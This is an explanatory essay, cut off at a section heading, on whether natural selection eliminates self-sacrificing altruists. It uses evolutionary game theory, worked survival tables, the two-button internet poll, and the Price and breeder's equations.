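# Does natural selection remove altruists from a population that makes life-or-death choices?

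## Why self-sacrifice looks impossible for natural selection to preserve

In evolutionary biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers an organism's own lifetime reproduction and raises that of another organism. It has puzzled biologists since Darwin, because natural selection replaces traits that lead to fewer offspring with traits that lead to more, and altruism by definition leads to fewer. The puzzle is greatest when helping can kill the helper. Suppose that some members of a population risk their lives for others while the rest look after themselves. A larger share of the cautious ones will survive to have children. If children take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer people willing to take the risk than the one before, and eventually, it seems, only selfish people will be left.

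Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man, and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871), made the argument about warriors in a tribe. A man who would die rather than betray his companions would "often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". Men brave enough to volunteer for the front "would on an average perish in larger number than other men". Darwin therefore thought it "scarcely possible" that natural selection could increase the number of such men. He limited this claim to selection within a single tribe, since a tribe with many brave men might still defeat its neighbours.

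Darwin needed an answer because, as Hale (2021) explains in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, one of the main aims of *Descent* was to reply to Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace had arrived at natural selection independently, but in 1869 he publicly doubted that it could account for the human mind and human morality. Darwin suggested that men within a tribe would learn that giving aid usually brings aid in return, and that they would come to love praise and dread blame. Neither suggestion does much to explain how selection could preserve self-sacrifice. A man who dies cannot receive aid in return, and while his glory may stir other men to imitate him, it gives him no children.

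### What biologists count as altruism

In this literature, fitness is the expected number of offspring that an individual contributes to the next generation, rather than the actual number. A young man who takes a 10% risk of drowning therefore gives up a tenth of his expected future offspring, even if he survives. Likewise, being killed by lightning at twenty does not lower a coward's fitness.

In everyday speech an altruist intends to do good, but biologists define altruism only by how a behaviour affects the fitness of those involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives sterile worker ants as the extreme case. They presumably intend nothing, they leave no offspring, and their labour goes into the queen's reproduction. The entry's other standard example is the vervet monkey, which calls out when it sees a predator and so draws the predator's attention to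 itself. A vervet that keeps quiet benefits from the others' alarms without taking that risk, which is the same difficulty Darwin described.

Two rules of counting keep the definition from becoming slippery. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, insist that costs and benefits mean effects over a whole lifetime, and that they mean absolute numbers of offspring rather than standing relative to one's neighbours. An animal that loses a meal by helping today and gains two from the same partner next month has not been altruistic. Nor has an animal whose behaviour gives it one extra offspring and gives each of its neighbours five, although it has fallen behind them. West and colleagues class both as mutual benefit, and they keep the word "altruism" for behaviour that costs the actor and benefits the recipient. (If the actor gains and the recipient loses, the behaviour is selfish;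 if both lose, it is spiteful.)

Under these rules, much apparent heroism does not count as altruism. Hauert notes in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* that a meerkat standing guard while its group forages sees the predator first and gets a head start to shelter. A warrior is not an altruist if his courage brings him enough status, and through status enough children, to make up for the risk. Neither is a seventy-five-year-old woman with grown children who drowns while saving a stranger's child, because her death does not reduce her lifetime number of offspring.

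Self-sacrifice here means altruism that kills the altruist or puts them at substantial risk of death. This is narrower than dying for others, because the person must still be able to have children, and the behaviour must be a net loss to them after counting everything they gain from it.

### Inherited strategies instead of choices

The modern form of Darwin's argument comes from evolutionary game theory. In ordinary game theory, each player has preferences over the outcomes, thinks about what the others will do, and picks the best reply. Such players must meet a demanding standard, which includes having consistent preferences over an infinite number of possible gambles. Experiments show that real people do not meet it, and insects certainly do not.

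In evolutionary game theory, individuals inherit their strategies from a parent and pass them to their offspring. They don't choose a strategy or need to understand the game. Payoffs are measured in fitness rather than money or satisfaction. A strategy becomes more common if its carriers leave more offspring than the population average, and rarer if they leave fewer.

The analysis requires game theory, and not just arithmetic about birth rates, because the success of one strategy can depend on how many others use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the idea to R. A. Fisher, who in 1930 asked why so many mammals have about equal numbers of males and females even where most males never mate. He answered that when males are scarce, each male has more offspring on average, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and the scarcity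 corrects itself. Richard Lewontin applied game theory to evolution explicitly in 1961, and John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the theory's best-known concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy, into general use in 1973.

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common, cannot be displaced by a rare alternative. To test a strategy, we consider a population of residents who all follow it and a single mutant who does something else. If the residents do better against one another than the mutant does against them, the mutant's line dies out. If they do equally well, the strategy is stable only if residents do better against mutants than mutants do against one another.

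Most of these models also assume a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else, regardless of family, neighbourhood or friendship. Human populations are plainly not like this, but the assumption makes the mathematics easy, and it is the natural first reading of "help whoever happens to be in danger".

### The replicator equation and the donation game

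Let *x* be the share of altruists in the population, so that the selfish make up 1 − *x*. Write *A* for the fitness of an altruist, *S* for the fitness of a selfish individual, and *M* for the population average, which is *xA* + (1 − *x*)*S*. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978, states that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average:

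rate of change of *x* = *x*(*A* − *M*)

With only two types, *A* − *M* works out as (1 − *x*)(*A* − *S*), and the equation becomes

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*A* − *S*)

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is positive whenever both types are present, so it affects only how fast the shares move. Whether *A* is larger than *S* determines their direction.

The simplest game to put into this equation is the donation game. Each altruist pays a cost *c*, and a random member of the population gains a benefit *b*. Selfish individuals give nothing and pay nothing, but they are as likely as anyone else to be on the receiving end. If a share *x* of the population is giving, then everybody, altruist or not, receives *bx* on average. So, leaving out the baseline fitness that both types have in common,

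*A* = *bx* − *c*

*S* = *bx*

and *A* − *S* = −*c*. Hauert carries out this calculation and draws the standard conclusion: altruists decline at every frequency, and the only stable state is the one without any.

The benefit *b* drops out of the comparison because help goes to altruists and selfish individuals in proportion to their numbers. Altruists raise everyone's fitness by the same amount, but only altruists lose fitness by helping. Multiplying *b* by a thousand would not change which type has the higher fitness, so in this model altruism's survival does not depend on how much good it does.

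Altruists are at a slightly greater disadvantage in a small population. An altruist cannot receive its own help, so it has one fewer potential helper than a selfish individual has. In a population of *N* individuals, the gap becomes *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), which now grows with the benefit. With eleven individuals, a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.5, selfish individuals are ahead by 0.15 instead of 0.1. In a population of thousands, the extra disadvantage is too small to matter.

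### Forty generations in numbers

In an example population, the payoffs are chances of living long enough to have children. Without help, 50 in every 100 newborns live that long. Each individual meets one random partner in danger. An altruist helps the partner, which raises the partner's chance by 30 percentage points and lowers the altruist's own by 10. A selfish individual does not help. All survivors have the same number of children on average, children are the same type as their parent, and the population returns to the same size each generation.

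Of 1,000 newborns, 900 are altruists. An altruist's chance of survival is 50%, minus 10 points for the risk, plus 27 points for the nine-in-ten chance that the partner is also an altruist, which comes to 67%. A selfish individual's chance is 77%. So 603 altruists and 77 selfish individuals survive, and altruists make up 603 out of 680, or 88.7%, of the survivors and of the next generation. In the rest of the table, as here, a type's new share is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness.

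| Generation | Altruists' share of newborns | Altruists who survive | Selfish who survive | Everyone who survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| 1 | 88.7% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 67.7% |
| 2 | 87.2% | 66.2% | 76.2% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 85.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 60.4% | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 28.6% | 48.6% | 58.6% | 55.7% |
| 30 | 5.0% | 41.5% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
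| 40 | 0.6% | 40.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

The gap between the types is ten points in every row. The altruists' share falls by little more than one point a generation at first, by about four points a generation when the two types are roughly equal in number, and slowly again when few altruists are left. By generation 40, about six of 1,000 newborns are altruists. Their share would never quite reach zero in the infinitely large population that the replicator equation describes, but in a real population a run of bad luck could eliminate them at any time.

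A larger benefit slows the altruists' decline only slightly. If help saves 50 lives in every 100 instead of 30, then 765 altruists and 95 selfish individuals survive out of the first 1,000, and the altruists' share falls from 90% to 89.0% instead of 88.7%. The decline is slower because the ten-point difference in survival between the two groups is a smaller part of a higher survival rate. Halving the risk to the helper would also slow the decline, but only removing the risk would stop it.

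The last column shows that natural selection lowers overall survival from 68% to about 50%. A population made up entirely of altruists would have a survival rate of 70%, and an entirely selfish one has 50%, so selection takes the population from nearly the best of these states to the worst. In the general notation, average fitness relative to the baseline is *x*(*b* − *c*), which falls as *x* falls as long as help does more good than harm (*b* > *c*). Selection can reduce survival here because each individual's survival depends on what the others do. The common assumption that selection makes a population better at surviving is fair when a trait has the same effect on fitness whatever the rest of the population is like.

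### Why a few selfish individuals are enough

The pairings in this example form a Prisoner's Dilemma. An altruist has a 70% chance of surviving when paired with another altruist and a 40% chance when paired with a selfish individual. A selfish individual has an 80% chance when paired with an altruist and a 50% chance when paired with another selfish individual. Selfishness therefore raises an individual's chance of survival by ten percentage points, whichever partner it has. The game is a dilemma because members of an altruistic pair are still more likely to survive than members of a selfish pair.

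Selfishness is an ESS. In a population of selfish individuals, a lone altruist has a 40% chance of survival while everyone around it has 50%, so its line dies out. Altruism is not an ESS, because a single selfish mutant in a population of altruists would have an 80% chance of survival while its neighbours have 70%, and the altruists would begin the decline shown in the table. Without such a mutant, the population would remain entirely altruistic, since the replicator equation cannot create new types.

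The result also holds when the fitness an altruist gives up depends on the partner, unlike in the donation game, where it is always the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two altruists get 11 units of fitness each, two selfish individuals get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist nothing. If pairing is random and a fraction *x* of the population is altruistic, an altruist's expected fitness is 11*x* and a selfish individual's is 20*x* + 5(1 − *x*). The selfish advantage is therefore 5 + 4*x*, which rises from about five units when altruists are very rare to about nine when almost everyone is an altruist.

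Ethan Akin proved the general theorem behind this in 1980. In symmetric two-player games where every strategy is present at the start, the replicator equation drives all strictly dominated strategies towards extinction. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy does better against every possible opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolutionary game theory adds a qualification that matters for life-or-death games. If the selfish strategy does better against some opponents and only equally well against others, the domination is weak, and the replicator equation need not eliminate the altruists. Darwin's argument therefore requires that self-sacrifice lowers an individual's fitness whatever the rest of the population is doing.

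### The five premises

The reasoning so far is valid. Given its assumptions, altruists must dwindle, whatever their starting share and however many lives they save. But the conclusion depends heavily on five assumptions, most of them implicit in the set-up.

1. Children inherit the choice. The calculation turned 88.7% of the survivors into 88.7% of the next generation, which is correct only if altruists have altruistic children and the selfish have selfish ones. If people acquire their willingness to take risks from teachers, stories or the example of others, the death of an altruist removes a person without removing the disposition. Darwin himself thought that a man who died for glory might do more good by his example than by leaving children of his own character.

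2. Every carrier of the trait acts on it, and does so before having children. The table charges ten points to every altruist in every generation. Yet a gene "for" altruism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, need only raise the probability of altruistic behaviour. If one carrier in a hundred ever met the dangerous situation, the average cost to carriers would be a tenth of a point instead of ten points. A carrier who met it only in old age might pay nothing.

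3. Help falls on random recipients. This is why the benefit cancelled. Both types received *bx*, and only the bill was different. Once altruists are more likely than the selfish to receive help, *b* returns to the comparison and its size begins to matter. Hamilton's rule, which weighs the benefit to relatives against the cost to the helper, takes this as its starting point.

4. Survivors lose nothing when a helper dies. In the model a selfish individual takes its 30 points from an altruist and is no worse off if the altruist dies in the attempt. It makes no difference either if the selfish individual's own partner dies for want of help. That suits strangers who meet once. It suits much less well a small band whose members will need one another again next week.

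5. There is one undivided population. Overall survival falls by 18 points over the forty generations, and nothing comes of it, because no other population exists that could outgrow this one or take its land. Darwin's own answer about competing tribes begins here, and historians still dispute how far he meant it as a theory of selection between groups.

If all five premises hold, natural selection must remove the altruists. Whether they hold is largely a question of fact, and the facts are less settled than the popularity of the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. Hauert remarks that the model has surprisingly little empirical support in biology. It remains largely unresolved whether animals are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma even in the textbook cases, such as musk oxen forming a defensive ring against wolves.

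Even if one premise is false, however, altruists may still decline. Weak inheritance only slows the decline in the table, whereas help that reaches other altruists often enough can reverse it. So we need to know whether each premise is true of the population in question and, if not, how much of the decline remains. The next sections first work through the survival game in which people most often make this argument, and then relax the premises one at a time.

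## The two-button survival game played over generations

The claim that altruists must die out resurfaced in 2023, and again in 2026, in debates over an internet poll about two buttons. Tim Urban of the blog Wait But Why posted the best-known version of the poll on 24 April 2026. Everyone in the world privately presses a red button or a blue one. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only the people who pressed red survive. Urban did not say what happens in an exact tie, which this section counts as a loss for blue.

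The question was already three years old. The earliest example in Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* is from April 2023, when about 2,600 Reddit users chose blue and 1,100 chose red. That August, the Twitter user lisatomic5 asked it with pills instead of buttons, and 64.9% of the 68,774 voters chose the blue pill. Urban's poll drew more than 95,500 votes, 57.9% of them for blue.

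These figures are poor evidence of what people would do. Walsh (2026), in *One Button, Two Button, Red Button, Blue Button*, treats both Twitter polls as curiosities because the two pollsters may have had very different audiences and the platform's algorithm determines who sees a poll. A different audience can reverse the result. According to a post on the forum The Motte, in its *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), rdrama.net users voted 90 to 10 for red when the pill poll on Twitter stood at 65% blue.

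A proper survey also found a blue majority. For YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), the polling company put the question to half of a weighted sample of 1,112 American adults: 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% were unsure. The other half saw a yellow button in place of the blue one and a purple one in place of the red, in case people were voting for their party's colour. Yellow got 62%. (Republicans did choose yellow more often than blue, by 63% to 49%, but each of those figures comes from fewer than 200 people.)

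YouGov's sampling reduces self-selection, but pressing blue in a survey still carries no risk and looks generous. Pirate Wires' *which button would you press* (2026) describes one poll with something at stake. Aella, who runs a small social media site called Glosso, asked a random tenth of its users to choose and threatened to permanently ban anyone who pressed blue if blue fell short. Blue won there too. But an account is much easier to risk than a life, and nobody knows how the real vote would go.

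### What a failed vote would do to the survivors

Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, reports that some blue-pressers argue that the survivors of a blue defeat would all be calculating people who put themselves first, because everyone willing to take a risk for others would be dead. A commenter in the *Culture War Roundup* thread had the same worry in 2023 and expected famine and war once "all the most pro-social people are gone".

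Freethought Blogs' *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* takes the opposite view, that "in the long run, cooperation wins". It grants that the dilemma has evolutionary implications, since people have always had to choose between cooperating with others and getting rid of them. It also objects that the buttons compress a billion small decisions into a single final one.

The button a person presses is only a rough guide to character. One commenter on The Motte decided that red was the public-spirited choice, because the worst outcomes are those in which between 10% and 50% of people press blue. Kreuder points out that a person may press red out of distrust of the majority rather than callousness. So a failed vote would spare some altruists and kill some people who merely misread the question. The evolutionary argument assumes a simpler world in which the choice of button is a fixed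 trait that children inherit from a parent.

### Red and blue as inherited strategies

Suppose the vote takes place once a generation, before anyone has children. Children always press the button their parent pressed. All survivors have the same number of children on average, and the population then returns to its former size. Fitness is therefore the chance of surviving the vote, which is always 1 for people who press red. For people who press blue, it is 1 if more than half of the population presses blue, and 0 otherwise.

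With 600 blue-pressers among 1,000 people, everyone survives, and the expected share of blue in the next generation is still 60%. With 499, all the blue-pressers die, and the 501 survivors have only red children. In the replicator equation, blue's fitness minus red's is 0 whenever blue's share is above half, so the shares don't change, and −1 at any lower share. Selection therefore leaves the share of blue-pressers unchanged while they are the majority and eliminates them in one round when they are not, whereas the altruists' share in the donation game fell slightly in every generation, however common they were.

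Red dominates blue only weakly, so selection need not eliminate blue. The payoff table in Kunnas's *The Egregore's Button* shows that red does better than blue if blue loses and equally well if blue wins.

Red is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy. Blue mutants in a red population die at the next vote unless they form a majority. Blue is not evolutionarily stable, because a red mutant in a blue population survives and has as many children as its neighbours, who inherit its red-pressing. Selection neither increases nor reduces the number of reds at this stage. Biologists would therefore call blue neutrally stable, but this stability ends once reds make up half the population.

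Commentators have more often used the terms of ordinary game theory, which distinguish the two colours less well. Open Forum's *Them or us?*, by the games scholar Steven Conway, links red with the Nash equilibrium and blue with the Pareto-optimal outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. If people care only about their own survival, all-red is a Nash equilibrium, but so is every blue majority, since nobody in it is in danger. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could benefit one person without harming another. All-blue and all-red are both Pareto-optimal, because everyone lives in either case.

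Blue-pressers also face a different kind of danger from Darwin's brave warriors, because blue-pressers all live or all die together. Only some warriors die in each battle, so a brave lineage shrinks gradually. Suppose blue wins 99 votes and loses the hundredth. Its average fitness over the hundred rounds is 0.99, almost as high as red's, but it has no descendants, because growth multiplies over generations and a single zero makes the whole product zero.

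### How long a blue majority lasts

Mutation is one of two processes that can wear down a blue majority without selection. Suppose that in each round one in a thousand children of blue-pressers presses red, while all children of red-pressers press red. Starting from an all-blue population, the share of blue after *t* rounds is 0.999 to the power *t*, which drops below one half at round 693. With 25 years to a generation, this takes about 17,000 years. Starting from Urban's 57.9%, it takes 147 rounds, or a little under 4,000 years. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, and a rate ten times lower would make both times about ten times longer.

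Everyone survives every vote before round 693, when almost half the population dies, so the earlier survival figures would give no sign of the danger. In the donation game, by contrast, overall survival fell slightly in each generation as altruists became rarer.

The blue majority may last if some children of red-pressers press blue. Let *u* be the rate at which children of blue-pressers press red, and *v* the rate at which children of red-pressers press blue. Without selection, the share of blue-pressers moves towards *v*/(*u* + *v*), which is more than half if *v* is larger than *u*. After a failed vote, however, mutation cannot bring blue back, because the new blue-pressers in each generation die at the next vote unless they become a majority within that single generation.

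The other process is drift. Even when everyone survives, some people happen to have more children than others, so the share of blue changes by chance. If each child's parent is in effect a random draw from the previous generation, the change over one generation has a standard deviation of √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*N*), where *x* is the share of blue and *N* is the population size. For 1,000 people at 57.9% blue, this is about 1.6 percentage points. Successive changes partly cancel out, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations. After about 26 generations, it reaches 7.9 points, the difference between 57.9% and half.

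For 8 billion people, the typical change in one generation is only about 0.00055 of a percentage point. By the same calculation, chance would take about 200 million generations to destroy a blue majority, or 5 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Chance alone could therefore soon destroy a blue majority in a village, but for humanity as a whole the threat would come from mutation or anything else that consistently shifts people's choices in one direction.

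Drift can also remove the red-pressers. Drift is unbiased, so the expected share of blue stays at 57.9%. Without mutation, the share must eventually either fall to half or rise to 100%. If *q* is the probability that it reaches half first, then 0.5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 0.579, and *q* is about 84%. In the other 16% of cases, the last red-presser dies without red children, and blue is safe until a new red mutant appears.

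In some models, chance favours cooperators. Schneier on Security's *How Altruism Might Have Evolved* (2016) quotes George Constable on a population in which cheats eat food that cooperators provide. When the number of cheats happens to fall, more food is left and the population grows. Cooperators gain more from such a fall than they lose from a chance rise. Constable compares this to a coin toss that wins £20 on heads and loses £10 on tails. The button game offers no such advantage, because everyone survives once blue has a majority, and additional blue-pressers do not make the population any larger.

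Selection favours neither colour while blue has a majority, so a very small incentive would decide the outcome. Walsh observes that groups of altruists are generally unstable unless the group penalises selfishness, for instance through fines or loss of status. If pressing red lowered a person's fitness by just 1%, blue would become evolutionarily stable. Even with the mutation rate of 0.1%, red-pressers would settle at 10% of the population, which is the mutation rate divided by the penalty. A 1% fitness penalty on blue would instead reduce a blue majority of 57.9% to half in 32 generations. The vote is private, though, so it is hard to see how anyone could penalise only the red-pressers.

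### Whether pressing blue is altruism

To count as altruism, pressing blue would have to lower the presser's fitness and raise someone else's. The effect of choosing blue instead of red depends on how everyone else votes:

| Everyone else's votes | Effect on the presser | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Blue already has a majority | None | None |
| Blue is one vote short | None, since the presser survives either way | Saves every other blue-presser |
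| Blue is further behind | Death | None |

The presser is never harmed in a way that benefits someone else. A decisive vote saves others without harming the presser. If the presser's side loses, the presser dies and nobody benefits.

Pressing blue can still be altruistic on average, because nobody knows in advance which row will apply. Suppose a woman considers every share of blue from 40% to 70% equally likely. She has a one-in-three chance of dying if she presses blue. With 8 billion voters, that range covers 2.4 billion possible vote counts, so the chance that her vote decides the outcome is about one in 2.4 billion. A decisive vote would save about 4 billion people, so on average she gives up a third of a life and saves about 1.7 lives. Kreuder makes the same point without the arithmetic, noting that the number of voters makes a decisive press almost impossible but also raises the number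 of lives that depend on one.

The result depends heavily on her uncertainty about how likely others are to press blue. If she were sure that each person presses blue independently with a probability of 57.9%, the chance that her vote decides the outcome would be a decimal with more than 40 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. Her own risk would be just as negligible, so pressing blue would almost certainly neither endanger her nor help anyone.

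In the button game, unlike the donation game, all of the help goes to other blue-pressers. This does not give blue-pressers the great advantage it normally would, because the help only removes a danger that red-pressers never face. At best, blue-pressers survive as often as red-pressers do.

Kunnas therefore denies that pressing blue is cooperation. People who cooperate give something up to produce something worth more, whereas a successful blue vote only lets everyone survive, which they would also have done if nobody had pressed blue. This argument is correct as long as everyone who presses blue does so on purpose. It also follows that red-pressers are not free riders, because they take nothing from the people who press blue.

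### People who press blue by mistake

Urban's question was about everyone in the world. According to Pirate Wires, he clarified that even toddlers would have to vote, each alone in a room and without help. Some of them would press blue regardless of the game theory. Walsh considers it legitimate, in a thought experiment, to assume that all voters understand the rules and press the button they intend to press. All-red is as good as all-blue only under that assumption, which is hard to keep when the voters include two-year-olds.

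A few mistakes could also lead other people to press blue deliberately. A commenter in the *Culture War Roundup* thread gave the example of one family. The commenter's sister suspects that her husband is colour-blind, and might press blue in case he does so by accident. He knows of her suspicion and might press blue to save her. The commenter's mother would then press blue to save her daughter. The commenter was sure of red at first but ended up choosing blue.

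Suppose 5% of the people who inherit red mistakenly press blue, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The table shows one vote in each of several separate groups of 1,000 people.

| Inherit blue | Inherit red | Press blue | Die | Survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 620 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 480 | 520 | 506 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 460 | 540 | 487 | 487 | 513 |
| 200 | 800 | 240 | 240 | 760 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 950 |

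A group in which blue wins loses nobody. An all-red group now loses its 50 mistaken pressers in every generation. The worst place to be is just below the threshold, where a group loses nearly half of its members. (Mistakes lower the threshold slightly: with 480 people who inherit blue, 26 accidental votes are enough to carry the group past half.)

If some people press the wrong button, a blue victory saves lives that would be lost if everyone tried to press red, so Kunnas's objection no longer holds. Those saved include members of the red type who pressed blue by mistake. But the rescue gives the blue type no advantage over the red type within the same group, because everyone survives when blue wins. Mutation and drift can still erode the blue majority as before.

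The advantage appears only in a comparison between groups. If an all-red group and a blue-majority group began at the same size and nothing else limited their growth, the red group would be less than half as large as the other after 14 rounds. Whether this could keep blue-pressers from dying out depends on how groups compete and how often people move between them. An all-red group could not gradually become a blue one, because it would have to pass through the middle rows of the table, where every blue-presser dies.

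Mistakes in the other direction let some blue types survive a failed vote. If 5% of the people who inherit blue press red by accident, a group with 460 blue types still loses the vote, but 23 of them survive. Blue types make up about 4% of the next generation and about 0.2% of the one after that. The trait nearly disappears within two rounds, but in a large population a few blue types would keep reappearing as long as some reds had blue children.

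### Games in which the group gains something

Kunnas contrasts the buttons with a dam that takes the labour of half the town to build. If nobody builds it, everyone drowns. Economists call this a threshold public-goods game, in which the whole group benefits if enough people contribute, including those who didn't help. Selection can affect helpers very differently in such a game, because a helper whose contribution is decisive also saves their own life.

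Suppose that in each generation the population divides at random into groups of five, and each group faces a danger. If enough members help, the group escapes. Otherwise each member's chance of survival falls from 100% to 50%, so the benefit of escaping is *b* = 0.5. Helping lowers the helper's chance by 10 percentage points (*c* = 0.1), whether or not the group escapes.

If the group needs *k* helpers, an individual's help makes a difference only when exactly *k* − 1 of the other four are helping. The advantage of helpers over non-helpers is

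*b* × (probability that exactly *k* − 1 of the other four help) − *c*

This is positive when the probability of being decisive exceeds *c*/*b*, or 20%. The button game has no first term, because a decisive blue-presser would have survived by pressing red.

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the name "volunteer's dilemma" to the game in which one helper is enough. If a share *x* of the population are helpers, the chance that none of the other four group members helps is (1 − *x*)⁴, which is 20% when *x* is 33%. If helpers are rarer than this, an individual is often in a group where nobody else will act, and helpers survive more often than non-helpers. If helpers are more common, their help is often redundant, and they survive less often than non-helpers. Selection therefore moves the share back towards 33% from either side, and neither type disappears.

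Games that need several helpers resemble the stag hunt, which takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all keep to their posts, while each is tempted to run after a passing hare. Biologists have extended it to groups in which some number short of everyone is enough. The same values of *b* and *c* give these results:

| Helpers needed out of five | Helpers die out if their share starts below | Otherwise their share settles at |
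|---|---|---|
| One | They never die out | 33% |
| Three | 24% | 76% |
| Five | 67% | 100% |

When the group needs three helpers, rare helpers benefit nobody, including themselves, and selection removes them. Once helpers make up more than 24% of the population, helping is worthwhile often enough for the trait to spread. It stops spreading at 76%, when there are so many helpers that one more seldom matters. The selfish benefit from the helpers but do not take over. Everyone then has an 88% chance of survival, compared with 50% in a population without helpers.

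Large groups are less favourable to helpers. If one volunteer is enough in a group of 20, the stable share of helpers falls from 33% to 8%, and the chance that a group contains no helper rises from 13% to 18%. Building a dam is harder still. If a town of 1,001 people needs 501 workers, one person's work decides whether the dam is built only when exactly 500 of the other 1,000 work, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. So even if everybody is certain to drown without the dam, selection can maintain the builders in this model only if building it lowers a worker's chance of survival by less than 2.5 percentage points. Kunnas is right that the dam is a real cooperation problem, but a town of selfish people would struggle to solve it.

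The helpers who persist in these games are not altruists in the strict sense. At a stable mixture they survive exactly as often as everyone else, because the risk they take is balanced by the times they save themselves along with the group. This balance is possible only if helping is less dangerous than the threat it averts. If helping meant certain death, helpers would have zero fitness and non-helpers would have at least a 50% chance of survival, so selection would remove the helpers however common they were.

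## How much of the choice is inherited

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people press blue, lose the vote and die. If children always copy their parent's choice, as in the last section, no one in later generations presses blue. Now suppose instead that each person rolls a ten-sided die and presses blue on any number from one to four. About 400 people die again, but the survivors' children also roll dice, and about 40% of them press blue. The deaths don't change how the next generation chooses, however often the vote is repeated.

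*The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter in a LibreTexts genetics textbook, lists three requirements for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ in some trait, the difference must affect their survival or reproduction, and it must be heritable. The dice-rollers differ in their choices and die because of them, so selection occurs within each generation. That selection changes the next generation only if the choices are heritable.

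### The Price equation

An equation from the early 1970s by George Price, an American chemist, separates the effect of the deaths from the effect of inheritance. According to *The mathematics of kindness* (Hordijk, 2016), Price was living in London on his savings and reading about evolution.

Let *z* be a person's value for some trait. Here *z* is 1 for people who press blue and 0 for people who press red, so the average of *z* is the share of blue-pressers. Let *w* be the number of children a person has, and let Δ*z* be the difference between the average value among those children and the person's own value. A bar over a letter means the population average. Then

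*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, multiplied by the average number of children. On the right, Cov(*w*, *z*) measures selection. It is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the two averages, and it is negative if people with high values of the trait have fewer children. The transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the average difference in the trait between children and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of children. Frank (2012) stresses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that this term covers everything the selection term leaves out, including mutation, upbringing and luck.

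The derivation takes two lines. Let *q* be the share of parents of a given type, *q*′ the share of children descended from that type, and *z*′ those children's average trait. The change in the average is Σ*q*′*z*′ − Σ*qz*. Adding and subtracting Σ*q*′*z* turns this into

Δ*z̄* = Σ(*q*′ − *q*)*z* + Σ*q*′(*z*′ − *z*)

Only the shares of the types change in the first sum, and only the trait changes in the second. Rewriting the shares in terms of fitness gives Price's version.

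If every survivor of the failed vote has one child, *w* is 1 for red-pressers and 0 for blue-pressers, and *w̄* is 0.6. No blue-presser has a child, so the average of *w* × *z* is zero, and the covariance is 0 − 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.40. Selection therefore subtracts 40 percentage points from blue's share, whether people inherit their choices or make them at random.

Exact copying and dice differ only in the transmission term. With exact copying, Δ*z* is zero for every parent, and the share pressing blue falls from 40% to zero. With dice, each surviving parent has a value of 0, while their children average 0.4. The transmission term is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which cancels the selection term. If a third of the survivors' children pressed blue, transmission would restore 33 of the 40 percentage points lost.

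Some theorists consider the Price equation empty because it is true by definition. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, agrees that the equation predicts nothing by itself, but replies that a child learning football needs to know that goals decide the match. In the argument about altruists, the equation helps us keep track of what it assumes. Anyone who infers from the deaths alone that altruists will disappear assumes that the transmission term is close to zero, which needs evidence about how closely children resemble their parents.

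### The breeder's equation

Most traits lie somewhere between exact copying and dice. To handle them, Frank splits a person's trait into two parts, *z* = *g* + *ε*. The part *g* is what parents pass on genetically, and *ε* is the rest, from upbringing to the person's mood on the day. Children on average receive *g* but not *ε*, so Δ*z* = −*ε*. If we scale fitness so that its average is 1, the Price equation becomes

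Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *g*) + Cov(*w*, *ε*) − Cov(*w*, *ε*) = Cov(*w*, *g*)

Only the association between fitness and the genetic part remains. If the genes affect fitness only through the trait itself, this association equals Cov(*w*, *z*) multiplied by Var(*g*)/Var(*z*), the share of the trait's variation that comes from *g*. That share is the heritability, *h*². The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection differential, *S*: the difference between the average trait of those who reproduce and the average of everyone before selection. The change in the next generation, *R*, is therefore

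*R* = *h*²*S*

Plant and animal breeders have long used this rule, hence its name. LibreTexts describes a field experiment in Illinois where breeders have selected corn for its oil content since 1896. In 1897 the average was 4.78%. The 24 individuals chosen for breeding averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. So *S* was 0.42, *R* was 0.32, and the heritability was about 0.76. By 2004 the same procedure had raised the average to 22.1%.

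If heritability is low, even severe selection changes the next generation little. The geneticist Bruce Walsh writes in *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023) that "one can get lots of selection but no response."

### What heritability does not mean

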